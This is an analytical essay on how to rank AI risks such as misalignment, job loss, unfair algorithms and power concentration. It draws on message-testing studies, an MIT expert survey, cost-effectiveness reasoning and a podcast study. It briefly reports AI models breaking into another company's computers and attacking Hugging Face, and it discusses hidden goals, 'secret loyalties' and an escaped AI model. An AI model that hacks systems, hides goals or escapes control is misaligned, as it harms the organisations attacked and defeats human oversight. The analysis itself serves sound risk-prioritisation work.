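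Concern also doesn't mean that people expect the disaster. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, for example, thought existential risks less likely than present harms.

### Jobs and children move people most

Trippenbach and colleagues used forced choices to find out which warnings about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

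Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. It measures how persuasive the messages are relative to each other, not in absolute terms, because someone who finds all four weak still has to pick one as the most compelling.

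Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest positive effect, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second worst in most groups, although they came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The test did not include messages about decisions biased by race or sex. The closest theme, inequality, did poorly overall.

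The team offers three explanations for why the extinction messages failed. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. The test did not compare these explanations. The paper discusses a counterexample to the first, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which was about nuclear war. It reminded a huge audience of death and still influenced opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

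If that reply is right, extinction messages might do better now than they did in 2025. OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers the following summer, so people can connect the warning with a real event. The Quinnipiac poll can't show whether they do better, because respondents did not have to choose between risks.

The results are also better evidence of which messages people prefer than of what they would act on. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

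The researchers want to build public support for rules against the most severe AI risks, including extinction, so they looked for themes campaigners could use. That gives them a reason to prefer a result where one theme clearly comes first, but no obvious reason to want that theme to be something other than extinction. Their ranking also fits the 2026 midterm campaigns, in which candidates talked about job losses and children's use of chatbots.

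### How 272 experts compared the risks

A voter may reasonably care most about her own job even if she thinks a cyberattack could do more damage. MIT's expert survey is the most detailed source for comparing how much damage the risks could do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository.

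The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. This is meant to let them learn from one another's reasons without deferring to the most famous participant. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers, along with written explanations, and could change their own answers. In total, 214 participants completed all three rounds.

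For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years:

1. Negligible harm, such as minor injuries or losses below $10,000.
2. Minor harm, such as more serious injuries without deaths, or losses of up to $1 million.
3. Substantial harm, such as 1 to 99 casualties or losses of up to $100 million.
4. Severe harm, such as up to a million deaths or losses of up to $10 billion.
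5. Catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

They did this once for "business as usual", where nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and once for a future where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also averaged the five levels to rank the risks by expected severity. These were the top five.

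| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart, so their order means little.

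### Where the three concerns rank

None of the three concerns is in the top five, so the strict claim fails here too. But experts gave misalignment roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. Misalignment still ranked lower because the ranking uses average severity, which also counts smaller harms. For example, a risk with a 25% chance of catastrophe (scored 5) and a 75% chance of minor harm (scored 2) has an average severity of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2, or 2.75. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (scored 3) ranks higher, even though it has no chance of causing a catastrophe.

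This scale gives rare disasters much less weight than a count of expected deaths would. Going from severe to catastrophic harm adds one point, as does going from negligible to minor harm, and human extinction scores no higher than a $100 billion loss. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about extinction.

Some worry about misalignment is also hidden in first place, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems.

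With practical measures, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%, below inequality and unemployment, which stayed at 11%. Only four other risks were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power concentration, and environmental harm. Discrimination, like most of the risks on the list, was between 5% and 10%. One expert wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", which would explain why modest measures do little about it. The estimate for misalignment may have fallen more because the panel considered it easier to reduce, or because it started higher.

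Saeri and colleagues also gave everyone a list of 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power concentration (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Misalignment, job loss and unfairness account for four of the 24 risks. Even if all four had ranked just behind the top five and every expert had chosen three risks, together they would have received less than 29% of the choices, so the loose claim is false on this measure as well.

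### Who was on the panel

To join the panel, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The panel included university researchers, government policymakers, risk managers from banks and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Only nine of those who named their type of employer worked for a leading AI company.

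The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general, because people who think AI risks are exaggerated seldom spend years studying them and may be less willing to fill in a long survey about them. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

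Each expert rated the severity of only the risks in their own field. Specialists may overrate the danger they study, and if some groups do this more than others, the order changes. But when every expert could choose top concerns from the full list, weapons, power concentration and dangerous capabilities were still near the top. The two rankings can differ widely, as with overreliance, which was 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity.

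The mix of specialists doesn't explain why misalignment missed the top five concerns, since 125 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in it, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 80 for power concentration. The mix could have had more effect on how job loss ranked, because only 66 claimed expertise in inequality and employment.

### How credible are the probabilities?

The survey's definition of catastrophe covered much more than mass deaths, so a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is not necessarily a 10% chance of a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, lists ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts were supposed to base their answer on the most severe. A risk with an independent 1% chance of reaching the catastrophic level in each of the ten kinds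 would have almost a 10% chance of reaching it in at least one.

The financial threshold may be the easiest to cross. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep losses from biased decisions below $20 billion a year, even with practical measures. That would come to $100 billion over five years, enough to reach the catastrophic level without anyone dying. Saeri and colleagues had first set this threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, partly because some existing harms cost more than that each year.

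The 18 risks overlap, so adding them up doesn't show that catastrophe is almost certain. If an AI system designed a virus for a terrorist, the same deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

The experts also had no record of accurate predictions. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournament participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. The paper describes its results as "broadly consistent" with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is weak support because estimates of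 2% and 20% would both pass that test.

The broad order of the risks is more credible than the percentages, since a panel that overestimated every danger by the same factor would still rank them correctly. But the order reflects what experts thought before AI models attacked Hugging Face, because the last round ended in November 2025. Experts had disagreed sharply about misalignment, partly because there were few past cases to learn from. Some thought existing systems had no real goals of their own, while others expected AI systems to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030.

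## Arguments for putting one risk ahead of the others

The experts on MIT's panel compared how much harm each risk could do, but severity is only part of an argument about priorities. Even when a risk is severe, extra money may be better spent elsewhere if nobody knows how to reduce that risk, or if thousands of people are already trying.

### Good done per extra dollar

One popular method takes this into account by multiplying three factors. Coefficient Giving, now the largest funder of AI safety, created the first version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a numerical one, which the organization, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each factor is a ratio:

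- Scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. A problem that receives little money scores high on neglectedness because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of its total funding.

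Suppose faulty medical software will certainly cause 10,000 deaths over the next ten years. Funders plan to spend $10 million on the problem, and doubling that would prevent 10% of the deaths. If progress is proportional to spending, an extra $1 million, a 10% increase, would prevent 1% of the deaths, or 100, at a cost of $10,000 per death prevented.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rogue AI system will kill a billion people in the same period, which is 10 million deaths on average. Funders plan to spend $100 million on reducing this risk, and doubling that would remove only 1% of it. An extra $1 million, a 1% increase, would remove 0.01% of the risk and prevent 1,000 deaths on average, at $1,000 each.

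| | Deaths expected on average | Planned spending | Deaths an extra $1 million prevents | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical software | 10,000 | $10 million | 100 | $10,000 |
| Rogue AI, 1% chance | 10 million | $100 million | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rogue AI, 0.01% chance | 100,000 | $100 million | 10 | $100,000 |
| Rogue AI, 1% chance, more spending | 10 million | $10 billion | 10 | $100,000 |

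In the first comparison, money spent on rogue AI does ten times as much good as money spent on the medical software. It does only a tenth as much good if the probability of rogue AI is a hundred times lower, or if funders already plan to spend a hundred times more on it.

Philanthropists expected to give roughly 170 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2015. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do less than a hundredth of the good it did then. But researchers now have misbehaving systems to study, which probably makes the problem easier to work on, and many people think the danger is much closer.

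### Problems with the method

Comparing different kinds of harm requires deciding how much of one counts as much as a given amount of another. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% counts as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The organization calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and says they depend heavily on people's values.

How broadly a problem is defined also affects its rank. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising part of it. Similarly, someone comparing "deception by AI models" with "unfairness" may favor the first partly because it is narrower.

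The total for philanthropy understates the effort going into misalignment, because AI companies also have commercial reasons to work on making their models follow instructions. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and allows for it under tractability, since extra money achieves less if companies have already tried the promising ideas.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms cancel, so the formula is just the good done per dollar "in fancy clothing". That is true, but the formula is still useful because estimating its three parts is easier than guessing the answer directly.

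A more serious objection in the essay is that the method assumes diminishing returns. People usually do the easiest useful work first, so later dollars achieve less. But work on some problems is useful only once it is complete, and the essay suggests that making AI friendly may be one such problem. Suppose a reliable method of alignment costs $10 billion to develop and an unfinished one is useless. An extra $1 million achieves nothing if other funders will provide only $1 billion, but it completes the work if they will provide $9.999 billion. In this case, extra money achieves more when the problem is less neglected.

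Partial progress on alignment probably has some value, since a method that catches half of a model's faults is better than no method. A representative of 80,000 Hours replied in a comment on the essay that such objections narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change but do not reverse their order.

### The case for misalignment

The usual argument for putting misalignment first is that it could cause an enormous disaster from which nobody could recover. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* explains why recovery matters by comparing two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Counting only people alive at the time, the second is about 1% worse. But survivors of the first could rebuild, whereas the second also prevents all future generations from existing. With one generation per century for 100 million years, that would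 be a million generations.

Future people can't vote or buy anything, so governments and companies have little reason to protect them from misalignment. Few people work on it full-time, so it scores highly on neglectedness as well as scale.

Critics reply that nobody knows the probability. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people can measure the chance of heads by tossing a coin many times, but a survey about unprecedented AI only collects personal judgments. They quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that "for existential risk from AI, there is no reference class", meaning no set of similar past events to count.

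A funder doesn't need an exact figure, though. In the invented example, the funder only has to judge whether the probability of rogue AI is above 0.1%, the break-even point beyond which it is the better cause. Anyone who refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide where the money goes, and in doing so implicitly assumes that the probability is above or below that point.

Actual estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by far too much for this reply to work. MIT's panel put the chance dozens of times higher than forecasting tournaments did. The panel and the tournaments defined catastrophe differently, but a method that depends on this number still can't produce a firm ranking.

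Another objection is that tiny chances of huge losses could determine every decision. If each of those million generations had 8 billion people, extinction would mean the loss of 8 quadrillion lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of it would then equal 8 million deaths on average, 800 times as many as the medical software is certain to cause. Any barely possible extinction scenario could then take priority over everything else in the budget. Müller and Spielkamp make this complaint about longtermism, using a 1% chance as their example.

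However, a 1% chance is not tiny. Few people would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in a hundred. The case for putting misalignment first also doesn't depend on counting future generations, because a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today equals 80 million deaths on average. A person could ignore every risk below one in a million and still put misalignment first. The objection defeats the argument only for people who think the chance is minute.

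### The case for fairness

Unfair software is known to exist. The hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, for example, was already in use. Fairness is also a question of justice. Müller and Spielkamp prefer moral views on which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. On such a view, a hospital that unfairly denies care to Black patients can't make up for it by donating to alignment research.

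Some unfairness is also easy to correct. Changing what the hospital algorithm predicted removed most of its bias. Few proposals for controlling superintelligent AI have comparable evidence that they work, so there is a strong case that unfairness is the more tractable problem.

The main objection to putting unfairness first is that its harms are smaller in scale. A biased hiring tool can keep thousands of people out of work, but it can't end civilization. Müller and Spielkamp would answer that adding up deaths is the wrong way to think about rights, and that mathematical methods favor extinction risk because extinction is easier to count than dignity or justice.

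The strength of the rights-based argument for putting fairness first depends on who is choosing. A hospital owes its patients equal treatment, and a government has a duty to protect its citizens' rights, so neither can treat fairness as one cause among many. But a donor who pays for alignment research instead of bias audits violates nobody's rights. A rights-based view limits what the donor may do, but it doesn't rank the good causes that remain.

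The donor could still judge an unjust harm worse than an equally large harm without injustice. 80,000 Hours allows for this, since people with different values can define scale differently. In the invented example, if the medical software neglected patients because of their race, the donor would have to count each death it caused as at least ten times as bad as a death from rogue AI. Many people would give injustice some extra weight, but probably not that much when lives are at stake.

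### The case for jobs

Most adults depend on wages, their own or someone else's, so a large fall in demand for human work would affect almost everyone. Politicians understand this problem and already have retraining programs, unemployment benefits and taxes to deal with it. Voters also respond more strongly to warnings about jobs than to warnings about extinction.

The objection is that workers have adjusted before. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed arguments about AI risk from a long-running podcast. The optimists' most common argument about employment, made by 17 speakers, was that automating routine tasks moves people into better work. Others said new jobs had always made up for those lost.

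Pessimists reply that AI may break the pattern. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and when machines took over factory work, many moved to offices. If AI can do office work too, it is less obvious where people would go next. The historical record comes from machines that couldn't reason or write, so it is much weaker evidence about machines that can.

Adjustment also may not help the people who lose their jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both told the podcast's host that AI or automation would eliminate jobs. Altman thought the transition would make society richer and was not a cause for concern. Dalio agreed that automation was beneficial on average but wanted governments to treat its effects as an emergency, because he did not expect the resulting inequality to correct itself.

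Job loss scores low on neglectedness because the government already spends heavily on supporting people's incomes. 80,000 Hours puts American welfare spending at $1.7 trillion a year, so another $1 million of income support would barely add to the total. But a campaign that persuaded the government to spend 0.1% of that sum more effectively would affect $1.7 billion a year. A donor worried about job loss could therefore do much more through politics than through direct payments.

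A government that responds too slowly to job loss can also compensate people later, although some will have lost homes or careers by then. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, which is a reason to rank job loss below a credible risk of extinction, but not to neglect it until unemployment rises.

### Power concentration and misuse

Solving misalignment would not stop people from using obedient AI for bad purposes. A ruler who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems replaced them and followed every order, that obstacle would disappear. Better alignment could even make such a plan easier by making the systems more reliable for whoever controls them.

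80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains why the organization moved this problem near the top. It had ranked AI first since 2016, mainly because AI might develop goals at odds with human interests. It now also worries that developers could give a system "secret loyalties", training it to serve them while it appears to serve the public. A government that used such systems throughout its army and ministries might not discover those loyalties until it was too late.

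So few people study these power grabs that 80,000 Hours thinks working on them might be even more valuable than working on AI takeover. It admits that the risk might look less pressing after more research, or that solving the other problems on the list might remove most of it. For example, a test that finds hidden goals in misaligned systems might also find secret loyalties, but that would help only if the people running the test were independent of those trying to seize power.

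Even those most worried about power concentration disagree about its likely source. According to the post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, some fear a takeover by the head of an AI company, and others by a head of state. Still others worry more about economic forces that could empower a few people who never planned to take over. These fears can lead to opposite remedies. For example, giving the government more control over AI companies would restrain an ambitious chief executive but help an ambitious president.

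Misuse doesn't require misaligned AI either. Swoboda and colleagues describe how an AI system designed to find medicines followed researchers' instructions to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

Yann LeCun argued on the same podcast that people can manage such dangers. In his view, a language model adds little to what search engines and libraries already offer, and building a weapon takes practical skills that a model can't supply. He also expected defenders to have AI at least as good as the attackers', so that a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk email.

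The point about libraries is less convincing now, because by late 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. LeCun's point about defenders is stronger, but it applies best to attacks that people can survive and learn from, such as a cyberattack after which a company can restore its files. In an engineered epidemic, people could die before anyone developed a vaccine.

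80,000 Hours lists power concentration among its core problems but catastrophic misuse of AI only as an emerging priority. This ranking understates its concern about misuse, because engineered pandemics are a separate core problem.

### When smaller harms add up

All these arguments treat the risks as separate, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned in 2024. She distinguished between "decisive" existential risks, in which a single event such as an AI takeover ends or ruins civilization, and "accumulative" ones. These build up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock it once could have.

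Suppose a country can survive a severe epidemic unless three safeguards all fail: reliable public information, a functioning government and healthy public finances. Each normally has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. AI-generated falsehoods, illegitimate seizures of power and mass unemployment could each raise the corresponding safeguard's chance of failing to 40%.

| Weakened safeguards | Chance that all three fail |
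|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.4% |
| Two | 1.6% |
| Three | 6.4% |

Together, the harms make collapse 64 times as likely, though none looks catastrophic alone. Restoring one safeguard reduces the chance of collapse by 4.8 percentage points if all three are weak, but by only 0.3 points if the other two are sound. Misinformation therefore has no fixed place in a ranking, because the benefit of fixing it can vary sixteenfold. These figures assume that safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely in practice, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

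Müller and Spielkamp propose a similar route to disaster. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and governments that no longer cooperate might then be unable to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route about as plausible as collapse through misalignment and think longtermists overlook it because it is harder to model.

A long enough chain of events can connect almost any harm to the end of civilization, but each added step makes the chain less likely. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chain has a 12.5% chance. Misalignment also depends on several premises that must all hold, so it has no automatic advantage. Supporters of either argument still need evidence for each step. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that it would take further research to show a bias against complicated risks.

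### Alternatives to ranking the risks

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should judge research by how much harm of any kind it prevents. They point out that a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so separating the two problems could hide a shared solution. They want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams, and funders to support research that isn't about catastrophe.

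Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophic risks would then lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still come first if it prevented more harm than work on other risks, though they suspect it wouldn't.

This is a good argument against choosing research by its label, but funders still have to rank projects. A funder with money for only one has to compare a bias audit with a test for deception. To judge them "on their merits", the funder has to make the same uncertain estimate of how likely deception is to cause a disaster.

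Müller and Spielkamp want priorities to come from democratic debate and evidence about people's experience of AI, not from calculations by a small group. They recommend assessing how a system affects fundamental rights before using it. They also think that calling superintelligence inevitable takes a choice away from the public, because people then discuss only how to control it and not whether companies should build it.

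That criticism applies to some technology executives but much less to campaigners who want to ban or pause such systems. Müller and Spielkamp also note that companies lose no money by worrying about superintelligence, since either it stays under control or their profits no longer matter. But people worried about superintelligence now propose mandatory limits that would cost companies money.

Giving the public more influence would make the choice of which risk to put first more legitimate and draw attention to harms that experts overlook. But a parliament or citizens' panel would still have to decide whether a disaster that might happen matters more than an injustice that is certain.

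In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani offered a more practical way around the disagreement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on the technology's abilities. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks.

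Many forms of resilience protect against more than one threat. Secure software and good backups make a hospital safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI model, so its managers don't have to settle which is more likely before paying for them. Under the three-factor method, resilience could be a good investment even if it addressed each risk less well than a specialized measure would.

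Resilience measures such as backups don't help a rejected job applicant, though, and they might be useless against a system that could defeat every defense at once. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. People who do expect superintelligence soon will want other protections as well.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

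Arguments about priorities would be easier to settle if people knew whether they disagreed about facts, predictions or values. To find out which, Koçak and colleagues studied 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The episodes are long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives.

Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the reasons for them, and a third model compared their work and produced the final version. The models sorted the reasons into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added unstated reasons that a guest's argument needed. The result was 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven reasons.

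The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different person, and did the same for jobs and for human relationships. When two paired conclusions contradicted each other, the models identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table shows the average share of each type.

| What the root disagreements concern | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
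|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitions | 4% | Less than 1% | 10% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction, and 86% of those about jobs, are over causes and forecasts. Values matter much more in arguments about relationships, where speakers disagree about whether an artificial companion can provide real human connection.

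LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, so their disagreement does not come from a clash of values. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add protections at each stage, as they did with jet engines over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to work without a single fault for a century or more. Their root disagreements are about whether progress will be gradual, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people would get a second chance after a failure.

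In a separate project, experts with opposing views discussed AI risk for months, and they too turned out to differ mainly over causes and forecasts. The discussions produced little agreement, so knowing the source of a dispute doesn't necessarily end it. Economists can eventually settle a forecast about jobs by observing employment. Waiting to see is more dangerous with a forecast of extinction, because if it proved correct, it would be too late to act.

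The sample is narrow. One host chose the guests, who included many technology leaders but few of the people most exposed to job loss or discrimination. Industry leaders were also less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. The reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

Language models did nearly all the sorting. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. But they did not check whether the models had correctly classified the disagreements as being about causes, forecasts or values. The thousands of pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would, because many of them share conclusions. The 7,477 pairs on extinction, for instance, come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions.

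Very few of the conclusions are about fairness. The models assigned each conclusion to between one and three topics, and only 50 of the 3,215 assignments were to bias, fairness and discrimination. Koçak and colleagues did not analyze disagreements on that topic.

They also compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, which is different from asking which risk should come first. Two people could agree that misalignment has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a hiring tool treats thousands of applicants unfairly. They could still disagree about how much future generations count, or whether a government may tolerate an injustice today to reduce a danger later, and better forecasts would not settle those questions.
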